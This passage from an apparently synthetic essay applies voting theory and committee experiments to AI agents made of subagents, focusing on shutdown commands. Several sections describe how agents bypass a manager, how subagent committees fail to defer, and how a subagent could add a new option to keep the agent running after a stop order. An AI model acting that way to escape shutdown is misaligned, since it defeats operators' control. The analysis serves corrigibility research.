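Agent 1 would wait if it were alone. But if agent 2 launches, waiting lets the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 thinks would lose money, so agent 1 launches too. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and the only equilibrium without random choices is for both to bypass the manager.

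When agent 2's campaign is running, agent 1's campaign adds $0.4u_1-0.4u_2$. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The condition on $\mu$ then sets a limit of 0.16, so agent 1 is too confident to defer. Even a small departure from additivity can stop an agent from deferring. If running both actions adds a constant bonus of 0.15, an agent with $\mu=0.4$ expects 0.55 once the other agent acts, which is above its limit of 0.5.

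Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate or make binding agreements. Their agents also act separately, while the subagents in a voting committee jointly choose one action. But there is reason to expect similar trouble in a committee, because a single vote changes the outcome only if the others are evenly split, so the value of each subagent's vote depends on how the rest vote. Even if each subagent defers to humans when tested alone, a designer therefore can't conclude that the committee will.

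### When a voting group behaves like one agent

The voting rule can affect whether an engineer can predict the whole agent's response to a shutdown command from a single set of goals, without modeling the subagents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a single agent if doing so correctly predicts how the group reacts when its circumstances change.

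The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the citizens. They also trained a neural network to translate each change into new goals for the countries, and predicted pollution by treating each country as one agent pursuing those goals.

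They compared the error of these predictions, in 500 new cases, with the error from assuming that nothing had changed:

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their utilities, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The country therefore has a utility function by construction, so the first result mainly confirms that the method works. The result for median voting is more informative because that rule doesn't add up utilities. Under *random dictator*, which draws one ballot at random, treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change.

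An agent that uses the random ballots Ngo prefers has the disadvantage of being hard to predict as a single agent. Lee and colleagues find a related weakness in averaging subagents' probabilities, which they liken to a random dictatorship. Averaging can never make every subagent better off by its own standards, while multiplying the probabilities, as they do, can.

The success of median voting in the simulation is little evidence about majority cycles, because the citizens had single-peaked preferences about pollution, which made cycles impossible. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test votes on several issues at once, where cycles can occur. Someone who modelled a committee voting on several issues as a single agent would have to include the agenda in the model.

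### Several people in charge

In the cases so far, the operators give one clear command. If several people are in charge, their orders can conflict, and the agent must combine those orders as well as its subagents' votes.

An agent with one operator can follow the rule that earlier orders remain in force unless a later one conflicts with them. An operator who says "continue" at noon and "stop" at one o'clock has probably changed their mind. With a team of operators, this rule gives control to whoever speaks last. Suppose five operators answer in turn whether the agent should stop, and it acts once all have spoken. If four say "stop" and the fifth says "continue", the agent continues, but it would stop if the same people gave the same answers in reverse order.

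A safe shutdown can take hours or days, and an operator who wants the agent to keep running can cancel it at any point before it finishes. Each side therefore has a reason to keep repeating its order. If shutdown were instant, an agent that obeys each order immediately would stop at the first "stop", and later orders would come too late.

The agent could instead treat all orders within a set period as votes in one decision and follow the majority. The sequence in which operators give orders then no longer matters, but someone has to decide when the period begins and ends. That person can exclude an opponent's vote by closing the period early, or overturn the result by opening a new one. If the operators choose between STOP, FINISH and CONTINUE, their majority preferences can also form a cycle. Even if all the agent's subagents want to obey, someone would then still have to set the order of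 the votes.

Letting any operator stop the agent but requiring a majority to restart it avoids some of this, because the last speaker can't cancel a shutdown alone. However, one mistaken or malicious operator can then halt the agent's work. Such rules also assume that the agent serves the team as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues leave to future work the case of several people with different interests, each directing their own agents, and expect it to be harder than the case of a single overseer.

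## How often majority cycles occur in calculations and in real votes

### Counting the profiles

Three subagents that each rank three options in one of six ways can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Suppose one of these contains a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. Each of the three steps needs at least two votes, which makes six votes or more. No subagent can support all three steps, because its own ranking would then be circular. Each subagent must therefore support exactly two steps and oppose a different one from the others, which leaves only these rankings, one for each subagent:

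$$x \succ y \succ z, \qquad y \succ z \succ x, \qquad z \succ x \succ y$$

A majority cycle can run in either of two directions, and each direction allows six ways to assign the three rankings to the three subagents. Cycles therefore occur in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 percent.

For a large committee, it is easier to calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists. If all six rankings are equally likely, a voter's preference between $x$ and $y$ has a correlation of 1/3 with its preference between $x$ and $z$. With many voters, the two margins follow a normal distribution with the same correlation, and the chance that $x$ wins both votes is

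$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\approx 0.304$$

Any of the three options could be the winner, so a Condorcet winner exists 91.2 percent of the time and a cycle the other 8.8 percent. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives the general formula for more options. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises quickly:

| Options | Three voters | Very many voters |
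|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

When there are very many options, even three voters will rarely have a Condorcet winner. Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that their chance of having one is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the number of options $n$ is large, so quadrupling the options halves it.

These figures also depend on what is assumed to be equally likely. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) assumes that every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, regardless of who holds which ranking. The probability of a cycle then approaches 1/16, or 6.25 percent, as the number of voters grows. Three voters can divide in 56 ways, of which only two are cyclic, so the probability for three voters falls to 3.6 percent. This assumption gives more weight to profiles in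 which voters agree.

### Shared and opposed interests

The political theorist Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, objects to the assumption that voters are equally likely to hold any ranking. Mackie argues that people live in the same world and have much the same nature, so their rankings will be correlated to some extent. Mackie adds that equal likelihood is the worst case, and that any departure from it makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows.

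A weak shared tendency can decide an election with thousands of voters, but three subagents can still differ by chance. Suppose each subagent adopts a common ranking half the time and otherwise picks one of the six possible rankings at random. In a very large committee, more than half the members then share the same ranking, so there is practically never a cycle. In a committee of three, the chance of a cycle falls only from 5.6 percent with fully random rankings to 2.8 percent.

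Sauermann calculates the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner and finds that some distributions of rankings can make one much less likely than it is when all rankings are equally likely. Suppose each subagent can have only the three rankings in the original example, each with equal probability. The chance that all three subagents have different rankings, which produces a cycle, is 6/27, or 22 percent. With very many voters, the chance of a cycle approaches 100 percent, because about two thirds of them then support each step of the cycle.

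Opposed interests can produce such a pattern if there are at least three sides. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) mentions a mayoral election in which several groups each have a candidate and people vote by group, but it calls its examples contrived. Two camps with exactly opposite rankings can't produce a cycle, since the larger camp wins every vote, so a conflict between "obey" and "keep working" is not enough. The original example has a cycle because the verification subagent adds a third concern, security.

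### Ballots and polls

Ranked-choice elections, in which voters put candidates in order, make it possible to look for cycles directly. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked nearly 2,000 of them, along with a large collection of online polls:

| Votes | Number examined | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
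| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 | 26% |

The American elections had five candidates on average. If all rankings were equally likely, about a quarter of such elections would have had no Condorcet winner. The actual share was roughly 60 times lower. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) likewise finds that the elected candidate was almost always the Condorcet winner.

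The online polls look more like committees. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options. A poll can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, which is common when few people vote, so 26 percent is an upper limit on the share of these polls with a cycle at the top.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates some of these ties and covers a wider range of data, including sports results and rankings of cities. Overall, 86 percent of its elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8 percent had an option that lost to none but tied with at least one. For the city rankings, the figures were only 37 and 28 percent. These rates evidently depend a great deal on the type of vote.

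The two American elections without a Condorcet winner were close. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had swapped the two, there would have been no cycle. The other was a 2022 school board election in Oakland. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls it the first documented cycle in an election where voters could rank every candidate. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by several hundred, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

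When there is a cycle, the choice of rule often decides the winner. Todd and Volić compared their method with three established ones on the 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner, and it picked the same winner as the others in only six. A Condorcet winner can also lose under rules not designed to elect one. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but was eliminated first because he had the fewest first choices. An agent that eliminates options this way could drop FINISH, a compromise that few subagents rank first, even if a majority prefers it to each alternative.

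### The dispute over Congress

Legislatures are smaller than electorates, and their members bargain and plan ahead. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles, and politicians who exploited them, had shaped American history. Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and disagreed with his conclusion.

One of these cases began in August 1846, when President Polk asked Congress for two million dollars to negotiate peace with Mexico, in effect a first step towards acquiring territory. *Wilmot Proviso*, from the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, describes how a group of Democrats led by David Wilmot proposed an amendment banning slavery in any territory gained. The House of Representatives could then approve the money alone, approve the money with the ban, or approve nothing.

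According to Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Riker claimed that the House's preferences among these options formed a cycle and that the least popular option, neither money nor ban, prevailed at first. Mackie replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that a correct reading shows no cycle.

The votes reported in American Battlefield Trust's *The Wilmot Proviso* support Mackie. The House adopted the ban by 84 to 64, so it preferred the money with the ban to the money alone. It then passed the amended bill by 85 to 80, so it also preferred the money with the ban to nothing. A cycle would have required the opposite result on that second vote. A defender of Riker could suppose that some members voted for the bill only because they expected the Senate to remove the ban, but would need evidence of what those members privately wanted.

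Mackie blames the bill's failure on "mischiefs and blunders" rather than any deep instability. In the Senate, an attempt to protect the ban by delaying the vote until the end of the day backfired. Time ran out before the Senate voted, and Polk got nothing. A committee can therefore fail to act even without a cycle, and a shutdown vote with a deadline could fail in the same way.

Riker's reading of a 1956 bill to fund school construction has similar problems. The House added a ban on segregation in areas that received aid, and the amended bill failed. Riker first suggested either a cycle or strategic voting by opponents of the aid, and later dropped the cycle. He then had to explain why members who wanted both the aid and the ban had not voted against the ban to save the bill. He answered that their constituents would not have accepted such a vote. But Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational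 actors*, points out that the same members did vote that way when the issue returned in 1957.

In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) reports that, by critics' count, Riker's school has found only a dozen or so alleged cases of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Dowding finds Mackie's theoretical arguments less convincing than the historical ones, but agrees that successful manipulation seems rare.

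The historical record is weak evidence both for and against frequent cycles. With three options, the amendment procedure leaves out the vote that would reveal a cycle, so historians have to guess how it would have gone. An engineer who can read every subagent's full ranking can check for a cycle directly.

### Pliny and the three verdicts

People can fight over voting procedure even when there is no majority cycle. In AD 105, the consul Afranius Dexter died violently, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or killed him on his own orders. The Roman Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen. In a letter translated in Roman Letters' *To Ariston*, the senator Pliny the Younger describes three proposals: acquittal (his own), exile to an island, and death.

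The supporters of exile and death sat together, planning to defeat acquittal first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny insisted that the Senate count all three groups separately, arguing that two groups that agreed only in rejecting a third proposal did not really agree. He got his way, but the senator who had proposed death then withdrew the proposal, and he and his followers joined the supporters of exile.

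The translation says that the supporters of acquittal outnumbered the other two groups put together, which would have made their alliance pointless. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, reads the letter differently: the two groups could defeat acquittal together, acquittal had more support than death, and exile probably won. Whitton illustrates this with shares of 45 percent for acquittal, 25 for exile and 30 for death. If those who wanted acquittal preferred exile to death, the possible procedures give these results:

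| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Count three groups, everyone sincere | Acquittal wins with 45% |
| Count three groups, death's supporters join exile | Exile wins, 55% to 45% |
| Vote on punishment first, then on exile or death | Punishment wins, 55% to 45%; exile then wins, 70% to 30% |

With these numbers, exile is the Condorcet winner. It could have lost under Pliny's procedure, but strategic voting made it win, which left the freedmen Pliny wanted to free worse off.

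### Preferences used to train language models

Cycles can also arise among the people whose judgments shape an AI system. Developers commonly ask human labellers which of two responses is better, train a *reward model* to score responses consistently with these choices, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

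They also calculate how likely a cycle is. With three responses, they find one in about 6 percent of all possible divisions of the labellers, in line with the 1/16 above. With $n$ responses and at least three labellers who rank them at random, the chance of a cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same holds if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. In that version, each labeller builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next response with a probability proportional to its weight.

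These theorems are about randomly generated rankings, so they don't measure how often cycles occur in real labellers' choices. The constants in the second version also depend on the number of labellers. If the weights differ and there are enough labellers for a fixed set of responses, the majority will almost certainly prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, which rules out a cycle. The result is therefore most worrying when there are few labellers and a very large number of responses.

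Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer that a model respond to a shutdown command with STOP rather than FINISH, two thirds prefer FINISH to CONTINUE, and two thirds prefer CONTINUE to STOP. Any set of scores for the three responses then contradicts at least one of these majorities. Liu and colleagues also analyse an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, in which two models compete to produce the response that more labellers would prefer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the trained model always gives that response. In this cycle, it would give each of the three responses a third of the time. This can happen even if the subagents agree, because the cycle is in the labellers' preferences.

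If no two options tie, any majority cycle, however long, implies a cycle of three options. An engineer testing a committee can therefore rule out cycles among seven possible responses by checking the 35 sets of three.

### Few voters and new options

Majority cycles are rare in public elections because there are many voters and they partly share views, but a committee of three has too few voters for the same effect. Mackie also expects legislatures to be more prone to instability than the electorates that choose them, which is consistent with small committees having larger yolks.

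A designer may also give subagents different jobs so that they disagree. If the deference and task subagents keep their original rankings, one of the six possible rankings for the verification subagent produces a cycle. If all six are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 17 percent, three times the figure for random profiles. An engineer who trains all the subagents on the same data might make them so similar that they rarely form a cycle, but they could then agree to ignore the command.

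Elections also differ from minds because the list of candidates is fixed before anyone votes, while a subagent that can plan may be able to invent an option during the decision. Levmore argues in *Public Choice Defended* that someone who keeps proposing alternatives can probably split any winning coalition eventually, unless the voters are extremely alike. In his example, opponents of foreign aid to Egypt could add conditions to the grant until its supporters disagree with one another.

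The same could happen with a shutdown command. Suppose the verification subagent ranks CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP, which makes FINISH the Condorcet winner in the original committee. It then proposes adding SAVE (a quick save, then stop):

| Subagent | Ranking with the new option |
|---|---|
| Deference | STOP > SAVE > FINISH > CONTINUE |
| Task | FINISH > CONTINUE > SAVE > STOP |
| Verification | CONTINUE > SAVE > FINISH > STOP |

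SAVE beats FINISH because the deference subagent wants the agent to stop sooner and the verification subagent wants a shorter insecure wind-down. CONTINUE beats SAVE, and FINISH still beats CONTINUE. If the subagents vote sincerely, first between SAVE and FINISH and then between the winner and CONTINUE, the agent carries on. This happens even though no subagent has changed its mind about the original three options and the new one, SAVE, looks like a reasonable compromise.

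Surveys of elections provide little evidence of how often cycles would occur if someone chose the options to produce them, because the surveys count cycles that arose without anyone choosing the candidates for that purpose. The agent's designer could guard against this by allowing votes only on options listed before the shutdown command arrives. The list would then have to include a safe way to stop in situations the designer did not foresee.

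## Experiments with human committees and individuals

An agenda setter can exploit a majority cycle only if the voters behave as the setter expects. Experiments with human committees test how people vote under an agenda and what they choose when every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. Other experiments test whether one person's choices can form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. This could happen if the person chose whichever option was better on most criteria.

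### A flying club chooses its aircraft

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. As Plott and Levine (1978) recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, early discussions had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands of fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club planned to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

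*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Levine and Plott designed the agenda for a club's choice of fleet. A meeting can't compare a few hundred fleets pair by pair, so the agenda was a series of questions, each of which eliminated many fleets at once. Levine and Plott used what they knew about the members' preferences to predict the answers, and arranged the questions so that the predicted answers led to the kind of fleet they wanted, which the club then chose.

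This was a real purchase, and the members cared about the result. But the club met only once, so nobody knows what it would have bought under a different agenda. In the laboratory, Levine and Plott could keep preferences the same and change only the agenda. They paid each participant an amount that depended on the group's choice, so they knew everyone's ranking in advance. The agenda had a large effect on what these groups chose. They concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range was.

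To predict such votes, they needed a theory of how people choose between *groups* of options. Their model allows for three rules. A voter may support the group that contains its favourite option, avoid the group that contains its least favourite, or pick the group with the higher average value. These rules can disagree even in a very small committee. Suppose the original three subagents first vote on whether to stop at once, and choose between FINISH and CONTINUE only if the answer is no. The deference subagent votes yes and the task subagent votes no under every rule. The verification subagent, which in the earlier scoring example gave CONTINUE 10 points, STOP 4 and FINISH 0, decides the result:

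| Verification subagent's rule | Its vote on stopping at once | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the favourite | No, because CONTINUE is still possible | FINISH |
| Avoid the worst | Yes, because FINISH is still possible | STOP |
| Compare averages | No, because 5 points are better than 4 | FINISH |

An agenda setter therefore needs to know more than the voters' rankings. A verification subagent that looked ahead would also vote yes, because it would expect FINISH to win the second vote. The agenda setter could not tell from the subagent's ballot whether it was planning ahead or just being cautious.

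The early laboratory groups had little opportunity to talk, and several theories suggested that free discussion would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, tested this by encouraging members to talk. The agenda was still the main influence on the outcome. Letting subagents exchange messages before they vote may therefore do little to protect them from an agenda setter.

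### Whether people look ahead

An agenda setter also has to know whether voters will vote sincerely or strategically, because in the original committee this changes the result of every order of votes.

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had people vote through a fixed series of two-way choices. At first the participants voted without looking ahead, but strategic voting became more common as they gained experience. Holding consecutive meetings with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than telling participants how many voters had each set of preferences. People seem to have learned how early votes affected the final outcome mainly through experience.

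An engineer who tests shutdown by rehearsing it many times with the same subagents recreates the conditions in which Eckel and Holt's participants began to vote strategically. If the subagents can learn from the rehearsals, an agent that stops in the early ones might keep running in later ones, even though its subagents' preferences and its agenda haven't changed.

Other experiments show that people often fail to look ahead. Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, used a simplified agenda and concluded that their results contradicted the claim that strategic voting is found everywhere. But they later saw signs of foresight in a different setting, where they charged every committee member a fee each time a proposal passed (Palfrey 2014, *Experiments in Political Economy*). Members sometimes voted against changes that would have benefited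 them immediately, apparently because they expected more changes and more fees. A few committees never left a starting point that was bad for everyone. A similar fee could discourage an agent from cycling between plans, but it could also keep the agent on CONTINUE after a shutdown command.

In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram studied plurality votes over three options in which majority cycles could occur. Some participants voted strategically, and how much they did so depended partly on what they knew about each other's preferences. In a single plurality vote, a voter mainly needs to know which options have a chance of winning. Under an agenda, the voter also has to reason backwards from later votes, which may be why practice helped Eckel and Holt's participants more than information did.

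In all these experiments, researchers pay people to have certain preferences and then observe how they vote. The results can show that separate people often need practice before they vote strategically, but not how quickly a subagent would learn, since a program could work out a three-option agenda exactly on its first attempt.

### Committees in which every option can lose

McKelvey's theorem implies that if every point in a two-dimensional space can be beaten by another in a majority vote, a series of such votes can lead to any point in the space. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested whether this happens in real committees.

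Sixty-five committees of five people each had to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member had their own payment chart, which determined how much money they would earn from the final point. Members could not tell each other how much they stood to earn. Each meeting started from a point that would earn everyone little. Any member could propose a different point, which replaced the current one if a majority approved. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

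In 50 of the committees, the payments made one point unbeaten. Palfrey reports that only ten of them ended exactly on it, but most finished nearby. For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that every point could lose to some other point. The theorem now allowed any outcome, yet the results clustered in much the same region as before. They varied less than the results of the committees that had an unbeaten point but played for low stakes.

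The experiment is good evidence that the absence of an unbeaten point doesn't by itself make a committee's choices chaotic. It is weaker evidence about what a determined agenda setter could do, because all five members could make proposals and nobody controlled the sequence. The change in preferences was also small. An almost symmetrical arrangement of ideal points has a small yolk, which limits how far each vote can move the result. Each vote can move the result further when there are three subagents with very different aims.

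Palfrey mentions a later re-examination of many such experiments, which found that a large share of outcomes lay in the uncovered set. This finding is also less reassuring for three subagents, because their uncovered set can include almost any compromise among them.

The power to end the meeting also affected the results. An earlier team had stopped each meeting as soon as one proposal had beaten five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott found that this rule would have changed the decisions of 17 of the 40 committees in their largest series, assuming that the members had otherwise behaved the same way. A subagent that can close the voting could therefore choose among several proposals that have each won a long run of votes.

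### Repeated decisions and stronger conflicts

Fiorina and Plott had each committee make one decision. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of their arrangements of ideal points but had each committee decide repeatedly. It confirmed that having no unbeaten point made little difference. But where such a point existed, the committees drifted away from it over time, which single decisions could not have shown.

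A further experiment in Cologne varied how far apart the members' ideal points were. In each of 20 rounds, a computer chose one member at random, who could propose a new point or leave the current one in place. The 48 committees of five worked on a grid of 200 by 150 units. The average distance between one round's result and the next was:

| | One point is unbeaten | Every point can lose |
|---|---|---|
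| Ideal points close together | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Ideal points far apart | 24.9 | 27.5 |

Moving the ideal points apart had a much larger effect than removing the unbeaten point. This is partly because the other members' ideal points lay between 2.5 and 4.5 times as far from the unbeaten point in the committees with stronger conflicts, so compromises between them were also further apart. Even so, a committee of purely selfish voters should stay at an unbeaten point once it reaches one. Of the 24 committees that had such a point, 15 chose it at least once, and 12 of those 15 later left it.

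Concern for others is a likely reason. The committees tended to move towards the member who was worst off, and in a quarter of rounds proposers suggested a point that paid them less than the current one. Voters chose the option that paid them less about 10 percent of the time. Some of those votes could have been attempts to influence later rounds, but proposals that helped the worst-off member were also more likely to pass.

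### Fairness and small differences

Options such as STOP, FINISH and CONTINUE differ from points on a blackboard because a committee cannot drift towards something in between. McKelvey and Ordeshook report experiments with a limited list of options in which the existence of a Condorcet winner did not determine what a committee chose. In another series of their experiments, members could trade votes, and the stable option won less than half the time.

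In an experiment Palfrey describes, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave three-person committees a list of options on which the Condorcet winner was not the fairest option. The committees chose the fairest option eight times out of ten. Each committee had a chair who controlled which proposals came to a vote, so this was not majority rule in its simplest form.

Suppose three subagents value two options as follows:

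| | STOP | FINISH |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Subagent 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Subagent 3 | 0 | 8 |

By strict majority rule, STOP wins by two votes to one. People in the same position might well choose FINISH because it gives everyone something. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein suggested instead that people don't bother to overturn a result for a small gain. If subagents 1 and 2 ignored any difference of less than 3 points, they would not replace FINISH with STOP. Salant and Goodstein estimated this threshold from their own experiment, and it then accounted well for earlier results, including those of Fiorina and Plott and of Eavey and Miller.

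Either explanation would make human committees more stable than the theorems suggest, but an engineer can't assume that subagents share these habits. A program that compares two scores will act on a difference of 0.001 unless it is programmed not to. Fairness also wouldn't always help the people in charge. In the table, the considerate majority finishes the task before obeying the shutdown command, while the selfish majority obeys at once.

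### When one member controls the proposals

Roger Kormendi and Plott (1982) gave one member of a five-person committee the power to block any proposal before it reached a vote, so a majority that wanted a change also needed that member's consent. In theory, this makes every point stable on the line between the point that was unbeaten under the old rule and the blocker's ideal point. They tried two different members as the blocker, and according to Palfrey, the results closely matched the prediction in both cases. Because the members' preferences stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that a change in procedure alone can move a committee's decision.

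People with this kind of power do not always use all of it. Palfrey describes a standard model, by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in which a setter makes a single offer that voters can accept or reject. Suppose three subagents would like the agent to run for 0, 2 and 10 more hours, and it will stop immediately if they reject the offer. As setter, the subagent that wants 10 hours can get almost 4, because the middle subagent prefers anything under 4 hours to stopping now. If anyone could amend the setter's proposals, it would end up with 2.

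When Eavey and Miller tested such offers, the setters got less than the model predicts. The Cologne proposers also gained from their position, but less than they could have. A member's ideal outcome paid 1,000 tokens, and proposers earned on average between 51 and 160 tokens more than in the previous round, when someone else was proposing. They may have held back out of consideration for others or for fear that voters would reject a greedy offer. A subagent trained only to get its way would have only the second reason to hold back.

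### Choosing a partner by three criteria

Committee experiments can't show whether one mind works like a committee. May's 1954 paper on circular preferences includes an experiment on that question. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
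| $y$ | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| $z$ | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

If each criterion had one vote, $x$ would beat $y$ on intelligence and wealth, $y$ would beat $z$ on intelligence and looks, and $z$ would beat $x$ on looks and wealth. The students as a group had the same cyclic preferences, choosing $x$ over $y$ by 39 to 23, $y$ over $z$ by 57 to 5, and $z$ over $x$ by 33 to 29.

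A group can choose in a circle even if all its members are consistent, so the individual answers matter more than the group result. Seventeen students chose in the same circle as the group, and nobody chose in the opposite one. The other 45 were consistent, including 21 who ranked the partners by intelligence and 12 who ranked them by looks. So at most about a quarter of the students behaved as though their criteria had voted, and for more of them a single criterion was enough to explain the answers.

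Even the 17 circles are hard to interpret, because each student compared each pair only once. If every student had answered each question at random, with the same odds as the group, about 19 would have produced this circle and about one the reverse, which is close to what May found. The students surely differed from one another, so this calculation doesn't explain how they chose, but it shows that such a pattern can appear without anyone having stable circular preferences. To distinguish stable circular preferences from random answers, an experimenter has to ask the same person the same questions many times.

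### Repeated choices between gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky did this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| $b$ | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| $c$ | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| $d$ | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| $e$ | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without numbers. The difference in shading between neighbouring gambles is hard to see, so a person might choose by the prize, preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$ and $d$ to $e$. The difference between $a$ and $e$ is obvious, so the same person might choose $e$ over $a$ for its better odds, which would make their preferences circular.

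Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose in this way. Each then faced every pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced circles, choosing $a$ over $b$ more than half the time, $b$ over $c$ more than half the time, and so on round to $e$ over $a$. Because Tversky selected these people for showing the pattern, the experiment can show that it exists but not how common it is.

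Circular preferences among these gambles would not be evidence of majority voting. The gambles differ only in prize and chance, so a vote between the two criteria is always a tie. If the same criterion always breaks the tie, the resulting ranking is consistent. In Tversky's explanation, the circle arises because people ignore differences below a threshold. A person or an agent can therefore have circular preferences without containing anything that resembles a committee.

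Later researchers doubted that the circles were real. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the statistical test in 1985 and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober pointed out that someone whose ranking is consistent at every moment, but changes from one moment to the next, can still produce a circle in the totals. This is Condorcet's paradox with one person's changing rankings in place of different voters' rankings. For example, a person who holds each of the original three subagents' rankings a third of the time will, over many trials, choose STOP over FINISH, FINISH over CONTINUE and CONTINUE over STOP two thirds of the time each.

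Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that a person chooses $x$ over $y$. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so if the person's ranking is consistent at every moment,

$$P(x,y)+P(y,z)+P(z,x)\le 2$$

The person with changing moods reaches a total of exactly 2, while someone with a fixed circular preference who never made a mistake would reach 3. Regenwetter and colleagues applied such limits to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other data sets. They also ran a new experiment with repeated choices between gambles. Most of the apparent cycles were compatible with preferences that vary but are always consistent.

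The same arithmetic applies to May's students if each student represents one of a single person's moods. Sixty-two consistent students could have supported the three steps of the circle at most 124 times, but the actual students supported them 129 times. Chance could easily account for an excess of five in a group this size, so the experiment is only weak evidence against consistent preferences.

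In a 2011 reply, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that a person can pass the new test without ever being consistent. Someone who chose in a circle half the time, and in the reverse circle the other half, would pick each option in every pair 50 percent of the time. The three probabilities would add up to 1.5, which passes the test. Birnbaum recommends looking at which answers occur together within a session instead of the overall percentages. For three options, the limits also allow two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities, so passing is not strong evidence of consistency.

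An engineer who finds a circle in an agent's repeated choices would likewise have to rule out a single ranking that changes between trials.

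## Tests of robots, learning agents and language models that vote

Engineers were building machines that choose by vote in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested voting in learning agents and groups of language models. Many of these systems add up scores instead of holding pairwise majority votes. Adding scores prevents majority cycles but leaves other ways to influence the result.

### Robots that vote on steering

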